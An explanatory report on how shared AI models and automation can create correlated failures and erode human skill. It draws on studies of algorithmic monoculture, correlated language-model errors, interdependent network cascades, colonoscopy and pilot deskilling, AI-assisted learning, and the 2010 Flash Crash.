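Sharing causes harm in bad years in the bank model, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also cause harm in ordinary years. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithmic ranking that is identical for both.

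The theorem needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

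In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 2 to either firm. A recruiter mistakenly ranks the best candidate last 20 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 5 per cent of the time. Their rankings are otherwise correct. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 7.84 | 7.66 |
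| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.26 | 7.80 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both adopt it they get 7.80 each, down from 7.84. The best candidate stays unhired only if both firms' rankings miss them. This happens 4 per cent of the time with two independent recruiters (0.2 × 0.2) and 5 per cent of the time with the shared algorithm. Sharing the algorithm would be an improvement if its error rate were below 4 per cent.

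The loss in this example is only half a per cent, and later theory suggests that small losses are typical. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), giving firms the option of a common technology can lower welfare only modestly if they choose rationally whether to adopt it. In the paper's simulations, firms that shared the average of their separate estimates did well, because the average draws on many independent judgements, whereas an ordinary shared algorithm supplies only one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but it does not rule out such a risk in other models of monoculture. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that welfare can improve drastically if firms with shared scores consider one another's choices when deciding whom to interview,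 instead of all pursuing the same top scorers.

These results are good reasons not to worry much about average hiring quality in normal operation, but none of them is about how much damage a shared algorithm could do if it suddenly broke.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

The three hospitals could buy from three different suppliers to make their failures independent, but this works only if the suppliers' models make mistakes on different cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 12,032 questions and the other with 14,042. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

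| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random choice predicts if a wrong option was tempting, so the differences between pairs are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A hospital group that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less independence than the number of suppliers suggests.

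Many of those models are now old, but tests from 2026 show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

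Consistency is also a poor safeguard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The sample is very small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

Resilience also depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking all the cases in which at least one model is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 questions in 100, both are wrong on 5 of these, and they give the same wrong answer on 4. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. The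 newer measure gives 4 out of 15, or 27 per cent, because it also counts the 10 questions that only one model gets wrong.

Neither figure can replace the "tenth" in the hospital calculation, because every model in an exam answers the same question while hospitals see different patients, and because a wrong answer is not an outage. Kim and colleagues came closer to a working system with a simulated labour market. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 firms that used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, the figure was around 20 per cent.

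This simulation includes no failures, so it measures how correlated judgement affects applicants under normal conditions. A test of resilience would need to add a shock, such as corrupting one supplier's scores halfway through, and record how many firms could still hire sensibly and how long the others took to recover.

### How much better a shared model has to be

A shared model that is much better than the alternatives can lower total harm. Suppose the three hospitals replace their separate models with a shared one, which cuts each hospital's probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.001 a year. The expected number of hospital failures falls from 0.03 a year to 0.003, but all three now fail together once in a thousand years instead of once in a million.

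Whether a shared model or separate models are better depends on how much harm a joint failure does. If it does ten times the harm of a single failure, the shared model's expected harm is 0.01 a year (counting a single failure as 1), against about 0.03 for the separate models. If it does a hundred times the harm, the shared model's expected harm rises to 0.1 a year, and the separate models are better. The two options are equal when a joint failure does about thirty times the harm of a single one, ignoring the rare years in which exactly two hospitals fail.

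This comparison assumes that the separate models fail independently. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, all three already fail together about once in a thousand years. The better shared model then has the same rate of joint failure and no single failures, so it is the better choice however harmful a joint failure is. Evidence that different suppliers' models make the same mistakes therefore weakens the case for using several suppliers as well as the case for relying on AI. The argument's weak point is the figure of 0.001, because a hospital would need a very long record to know that a model fails so rarely, and each major update changes the model.

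### Two networks that need each other

The failures discussed so far coincide because they share a cause. Failures can also cascade from one component to another, and how far they spread depends on the pattern of dependence. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and the links within each network are random. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

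The model starts by destroying some stations at random, together with their computers. This cuts other stations off from the main cluster, so they and their computers fail. Losing those computers cuts off other computers, whose stations then fail, and so on until the failures stop or nothing is left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the share that still works at the end. For a single network,

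P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. With two interdependent networks of equal density, both the node and its partner need such a link, so the expression is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square is what makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is roughly pkP, so a small working cluster can sustain itself as long as pk is above 1. In the second it is roughly pk²P², which is smaller than P when P is small enough, so a small cluster always shrinks away. These are the solutions for an average of four links per node:

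| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when the damage reaches 75 per cent. The interdependent pair looks only moderately worse until about 38.6 per cent damage, when it fails completely. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

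Near the threshold, even watching the cascade would give little warning of collapse. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network and damage just beyond the threshold, the cascade slowed almost to a halt. The networks then stabilised in some runs and disintegrated completely in others.

The model assumes that nobody repairs anything during the cascade, that no node has a backup, and that a large group of nodes cut off from the main cluster stops working even if it could have managed alone. The assumption of strict dependence does not hold for a hospital with its own generator while the fuel lasts. It fits better where a grid operator can schedule generation only with forecasts from a data centre that draws its power from the same grid.

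### Links that help and links that harm

Heavily connected nodes, or hubs, usually protect a single network against random failure, because a random failure is much more likely to hit one of the many nodes with few links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this advantage reverses in interdependent networks. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does. If the average number of links is fixed, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easily cut off.

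Hubs also make a network vulnerable to targeted attack. Priester, Schmitt and Peixoto (2014), in *Limits and trade-offs of topological network robustness*, searched for the networks that best withstand both random removal of nodes and removal aimed at the best-connected ones. The best protection against random failure was a small core of hubs with everything else attached to it. In sparse networks, with an average of two links per node or fewer, this design had no robustness against targeted removal. Highly optimised tolerance in the forest model involves the same kind of trade-off. The best compromises added a third group of nodes with strong links to one another and only weak links to the core. Hospitals that all rely on a few large AI suppliers have something like the hub design, and a group of hospitals that could keep working together without those suppliers would resemble the third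 group.

Kott and Abdelzaher (2016), in *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks*, point out that an extra path between two parts adds redundancy but also gives failure another way to spread, possibly one the designer has not noticed. Failure can also spread through links between people. Kott and Abdelzaher cite experiments on military command in which closer collaboration could lead people to accept a colleague's wrong interpretation.

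Links can also spread a loss so thinly that nobody fails. Suppose ten hospitals have ten spare beds each. If 60 casualties arrive at one hospital with no links to the others, 50 get no bed. If the ten share the patients equally, each takes six and has room for them. But if 150 casualties arrive and the hospitals still share them equally, each receives 15 and all ten are overwhelmed, whereas only one would be without links. If each hospital can instead refuse transfers once its beds are full, 100 of the 150 patients get beds and nine hospitals keep working normally.

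### Preventing small blackouts

The network models above leave out how a power grid changes in response to its own failures. David Newman, Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and their colleagues modelled these changes over long periods. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) uses approximate models of a whole grid to study series of blackouts instead of reconstructing particular ones. Demand in the simulated grid grows slowly. When a line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits and upgrades pull it back, so large cascades tend to remain possible.

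Newman, Carreras and colleagues used such a simulation in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* to test ways of reducing blackouts. They found that efforts to prevent small blackouts can make large ones more frequent. Small and large blackouts arise from the same process, so preventing the small ones can change how the rest of the system behaves. For instance, if small failures no longer reveal where the grid is weak, demand may grow further before engineers strengthen it.

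Records from real grids suggest that blackout sizes follow a power law over much of their range, so large blackouts are rarer than small ones but still frequent enough to account for much of the harm. In an invented example, a grid has 100 blackouts affecting 1,000 homes each, ten affecting 10,000 and one affecting 100,000. If a new control system halves the number of the smallest blackouts and doubles the number of the largest, the number of blackouts falls from 111 to 62, but the number of homes that lose power rises from 300,000 to 350,000. The simulations show that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens on real grids.

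An AI dispatcher that was very good at preventing small overloads could have this effect if planners treated years with few failures as a reason to postpone new lines. If planners instead based upgrades on how heavily the lines were loaded, the dispatcher's success would no longer delay those upgrades.

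## Human skill as a reserve: a model and experiments

If an emergency department's forecasting model fails, somebody has to write the rota by hand. A head nurse who did this every day for ten years will probably manage, but a successor who has only ever approved the model's rota may not. The hospital's figures would not reveal this beforehand, because nobody needed the skill while the model worked. This skill is a form of slack, like spare beds, but unlike beds it deteriorates when unused.

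### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, designers who think the human operator is unreliable try to remove that person from the system. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it cannot handle a situation. The operator must then deal with rare, difficult cases without getting the practice they require.

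Taking over control of a plant requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may also make the output swing, and may then be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control.

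Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by acting on it and seeing the result, and recall easily only if they use it often. The operator must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn this, but an emergency does not allow for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time of a take-over, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having practised less.

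Even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. This conflicts with the ideal of graceful degradation, because an operator may not notice a gradual loss of function. An alarm at the start of the decline would resolve the conflict, if somebody makes sure that the alarm works.

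Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training. The paper is a short argument that draws on scattered studies of operators. It gives no estimate of how fast skill fades or how often the loss leads to an accident.

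### A model of skill that needs use

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, turns a similar idea into equations. Adaptive capacity is a stock, z, between 0 and 1. People maintain it through exploration, which means diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own errors. AI changes the amount of exploration, s:

s = s₀ − αa

Here a is the intensity of AI assistance, from 0 to 1, and s₀ is the amount of exploration without AI. The substitution coefficient, α, measures how much exploration AI displaces. It is positive if the AI supplies answers that people would otherwise have worked out, and negative if the AI leads people to explore more, for instance by proposing rival explanations for them to test.

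The stock then changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term describes how exploration rebuilds skill, at a rate set by η. The second describes how skill decays, at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ determines how strongly rebuilding depends on existing skill. When γ is above 1, an hour of practice achieves more in a department that still has mentors and good routines than in one that has lost them.

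With γ = 2, the stock holds steady above zero at the two levels

z = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4q)), where q = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs)

This is the formula for the harvested fish stock, with q in place of the harvest. The stable level is now the high state of skill, and the tipping level is the minimum viable level. Battu's illustration uses η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.60:

| AI intensity | Exploration | High state | Minimum viable level |
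|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.583 | Below 0.50 | None | None |

Raising AI use from 0 to 0.25 reduces the stock of human skill by less than a tenth, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the stock by about twice that amount. Above 0.583, the high-skill state no longer exists, and skill is lost however much people had at the start.

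The model also has hysteresis. If a department starts with a skill level of 0.95 and goes straight to full AI use, its skill falls to about 0.19 after three units of time (the length of a unit is unspecified). If managers then reduce AI intensity to 0.5, skill keeps falling, because the minimum viable level at that intensity is 0.29. If they remove AI completely, the minimum is 0.05 and skill slowly recovers. After six units at full AI use, skill is about 0.02 and won't recover even if managers remove AI completely. The department would then need retraining to lift its skill back above the minimum.

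These results depend on γ being above 1. With γ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, skill settles at 0.96 without AI, 0.80 at an intensity of 0.5 and 0.25 at full intensity, and it recovers whenever people stop using AI. Before AI arrives, skill is nearly the same in both versions (0.95 with γ above 1 and 0.96 with γ = 1), so a department cannot tell from its current level of skill whether AI use would cause a gradual decline or a sudden collapse. Battu argues that γ can be expected to exceed 1 because learning relies on mentors and prior knowledge, but gives no measurement of it. The other numbers are also illustrative, and Battu says they are not calibrated, so 0.583 cannot be taken as a safe limit for a hospital.

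The sign of α matters just as much. If α were −0.20, an AI intensity of 0.5 would raise exploration to 0.95 and the high state to 0.99, and lower the minimum viable level to 0.01. The same language model could raise or lower exploration, depending on whether staff see its answer before or after they make their own diagnosis.

Battu also explains why a loss of skill could stay hidden. A barrier of height ΔV separates an organisation's familiar routine from a better one. The organisation escapes its routine at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−κΔV/(Dz)), where κ is the pull of the current routine and D is the strength of experimentation. If a fall in z from 0.95 to 0.71 halves the chance of some small change in working practice, the same fall cuts the chance of a change with a barrier three times as high to about an eighth of its earlier value. The department would still handle ordinary days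 well but would be much less likely to reorganise itself for something it had never seen.

Individual users may have little reason to limit their AI use, because they receive the time savings while others share the harm from lost skill. In the model, they therefore adopt more substitutive AI than is best for society, although some AI use benefits both users and society.

The argument contains three separate claims: that skill falls when people stop practising, that this fall does harm in a crisis, and that there is a threshold below which skill does not come back by itself. Most of the available research concerns only the first.

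### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Autopilots have done much of airline pilots' work for decades, so pilots offer a longer record of how automation affects skill than users of modern AI do. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Airlines had not assigned pilots to the two fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

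Stephen Casner and colleagues found a less uniform loss of skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. Manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

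Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation for years. But the two studies are reasonably consistent if hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but remains usable. The result also suggests that supervising a machine attentively preserves some of the skill. In Battu's terms, the amount of automation does not determine the amount of exploration.

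### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before and after the introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate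 without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The doctors' circumstances also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the unaided rate before the centres introduced AI. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than the AI could make up, or something else had lowered detection in that period.

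Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time does not explain the result, because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months. That argument counts equally against a real loss of skill. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in attention, which might return much faster than a lost skill.

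Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
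| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, so there was no sign of lasting skill loss or improvement. The trial was prospective and covered 5,013 examinations, which makes it stronger than the Polish study in several respects, but it does not rule out a sizeable effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group was gaining experience throughout, which could mask some loss.

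Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish design is more relevant to resilience, since an outage affects people who were using AI the day before. The Norwegian results are averaged over many examinations after the AI was removed, so they might not reveal a bad first week.

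Other work on colonoscopy is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the finding a reassuring signal, though doctors might have improved over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective comparison of only six doctors, reports better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

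### Learning a skill with AI help

The Polish doctors learned their skills before they used AI. By contrast, Bainbridge's later generation of operators relied on a machine from the start, and such people may never acquire the skill. Experiments can test this failure to learn more easily than the slow decay of a skill, since people can learn something small in about an hour.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 per cent, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to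 fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails.

The way people used the assistant went with large differences in what they learned:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
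| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The randomised comparison is more reliable, but it measured knowledge right after one short session with a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents that write code without needing detailed requests, but they did not test one. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

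Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a larger randomised trial on school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, students practised with their books and notes, with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

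| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | No difference |

Practice scores were therefore a very poor measure of what students had learned. The tutoring version avoided the damage, but students learned no more with it than with books and notes. This is a weaker result than Battu's complementary case, where AI adds to skill. The trial took place in one school with a 2023 model, and the sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum.

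AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but learning gains did not differ significantly between the two groups that received hints. Both this experiment and the Turkish trial suggest that the form of the help matters, since hints leave some of the work to the student.

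There is good experimental evidence that AI that supplies answers can stop people from acquiring a skill, at least over an hour or a few lessons. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is weaker and mixed. The flying studies support the claim that automation in general causes some decay, more in some skills than in others.

### When lost skill does harm

None of the AI experiments tested people during a crisis. The Polish and Norwegian doctors performed routine examinations, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Shen and Tamkin's debugging result is suggestive, because somebody has to debug AI-written code when it fails, but it comes from a quiz rather than from repairing a broken service while customers wait.

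The clearest example of the danger comes from older automation. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This is close to what Bainbridge described, except that the co-pilots had never been trained in the skill. The crew also faced confusing alarms and instruments. A single accident can show that missing practice may contribute to a disaster, but not how often it does.

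Judged only by average detection rates, AI may be worth using even if doctors lose some skill. Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent, but the doctors' unaided rate drops to 22 per cent. If the AI is unavailable one day in a hundred, the clinic still detects adenomas in 33.9 per cent of examinations. The clinic would do worse than it did before AI only if the AI were unavailable more than half the time.

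Lost skill should do the most harm where work cannot wait, in what Perrow called tightly coupled systems. A clinic whose AI fails can postpone colonoscopies until the next day, but a flight crew has to keep flying the aircraft, and an emergency department has to treat the casualties of a coach crash as they arrive. Lost skill should also do more harm when many organisations lose the same AI at once, because they cannot borrow skilled staff from one another. These predictions follow from the earlier models, but no experiment has yet measured the effects with AI users. Outages and bans of AI services could provide natural experiments.

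### The missing evidence for a threshold

To show that a threshold exists, researchers would have to raise people's exposure to AI, then lower it, and find that some of them fail to recover at a level of AI use where they had previously done well. None of the experiments described here does this, and a gradual decline in skill, even a large one, is not evidence of a threshold.

The Norwegian trial comes closest, because its doctors went back to working without AI. It found no lasting loss of skill, which is evidence against a low threshold in that kind of work. It does not rule out a threshold at higher exposure, since most of the experienced doctors performed only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI. The pilots in the simulator had kept most of their handling skill after much longer use of automation, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of manual skill.

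Battu proposes a stronger test, in which different groups reach the same level of AI assistance by different routes. If they then perform equally well on unfamiliar problems, only current use matters and the model's stock of skill is unnecessary. If their performance depends on their history, a retraining programme for randomly chosen members could show whether raising people's skill above some level lets them keep improving. Researchers would also have to vary how long people use AI. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but it compared separate studies and did not follow people as their exposure rose and fell.

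A threshold seems more plausible for an organisation than for one person. A nurse who has forgotten how to write a rota can easily relearn it from a colleague who still knows how. But if those colleagues have all retired and their successors have only ever used the model, nobody in the department can teach the skill, and switching the model off will not bring it back. A value of γ above 1 is meant to describe this situation. An experiment that lasts an afternoon or three months cannot detect it, because the loss would develop only as fast as the department replaces its staff.

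## Market records and trading experiments

Markets are a good place to look for real cascades because automated traders have been reacting to one another there for decades and the records are detailed. Exchanges log every trade to the second, and regulators can find out which accounts were on each side. Hospitals, by comparison, seldom keep records detailed enough to show how a shock spread through them.

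### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, give the official account of this Flash Crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

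The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the morning. Waiting buy orders give a market slack because they let people sell immediately without pushing the price down far.

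At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. The group had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

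High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell constantly and hold very little, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. If two firms trade the same 1,000 contracts between themselves ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and an algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of volume sells another 900, although neither firm holds more contracts than before.

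During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51. It sold more than half of its contracts after the halt, while prices were recovering, and did no obvious damage once buyers had returned.

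### How each firm's protection removed buyers

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders did about a third of E-mini trading before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the trading halt, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought.

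Holding few contracts protects a trading firm from ruin if the price falls. But the firms' combined limits on holdings also determined how much selling they could absorb, and the excess selling was at least five times that amount. The high trading volume had made it hard to see how small this capacity was.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the previous days. The market could therefore fail without a malfunction in these traders' computers. Other traders absorbed most of the excess selling, and many of them probably bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. This helped the futures market but spread the selling to the stock market.

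A second crisis began there at about 2:45. Many firms that normally offered to buy shares had set their systems to pause after a large price move. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, how much the firm had already lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many stopped trading altogether. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

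In an invented example of how such pauses combine, five firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and each will stop buying if the price falls by 5 per cent. Somebody sells 2,000 shares, which uses up two firms' offers and pushes the price down by 5 per cent. The other three firms then withdraw their offers for 3,000 shares, and the next seller finds no buyer. Each firm that withdrew has avoided a loss, much as each bank in the diversification model reduced its own risk while making joint failure more likely.

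When the real offers disappeared, some sell orders met "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled them. But over 98 per cent of shares changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

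### When a trading halt helps

The exchange's pause seems to have helped, while the firms' pauses made things worse. During the exchange's five-second halt, nobody could trade, but everyone could enter, change or withdraw orders. The exchange then held an auction to set a restart price. This gave buyers time to return before the next sale. When a firm paused on its own, its offers disappeared while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

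The timing suggests that the halt stopped the fall, but one event cannot show what would have happened without it. Regulators were persuaded enough to introduce a five-minute trading pause for any share in a pilot group whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The existing market-wide halts had not taken effect during the crash.

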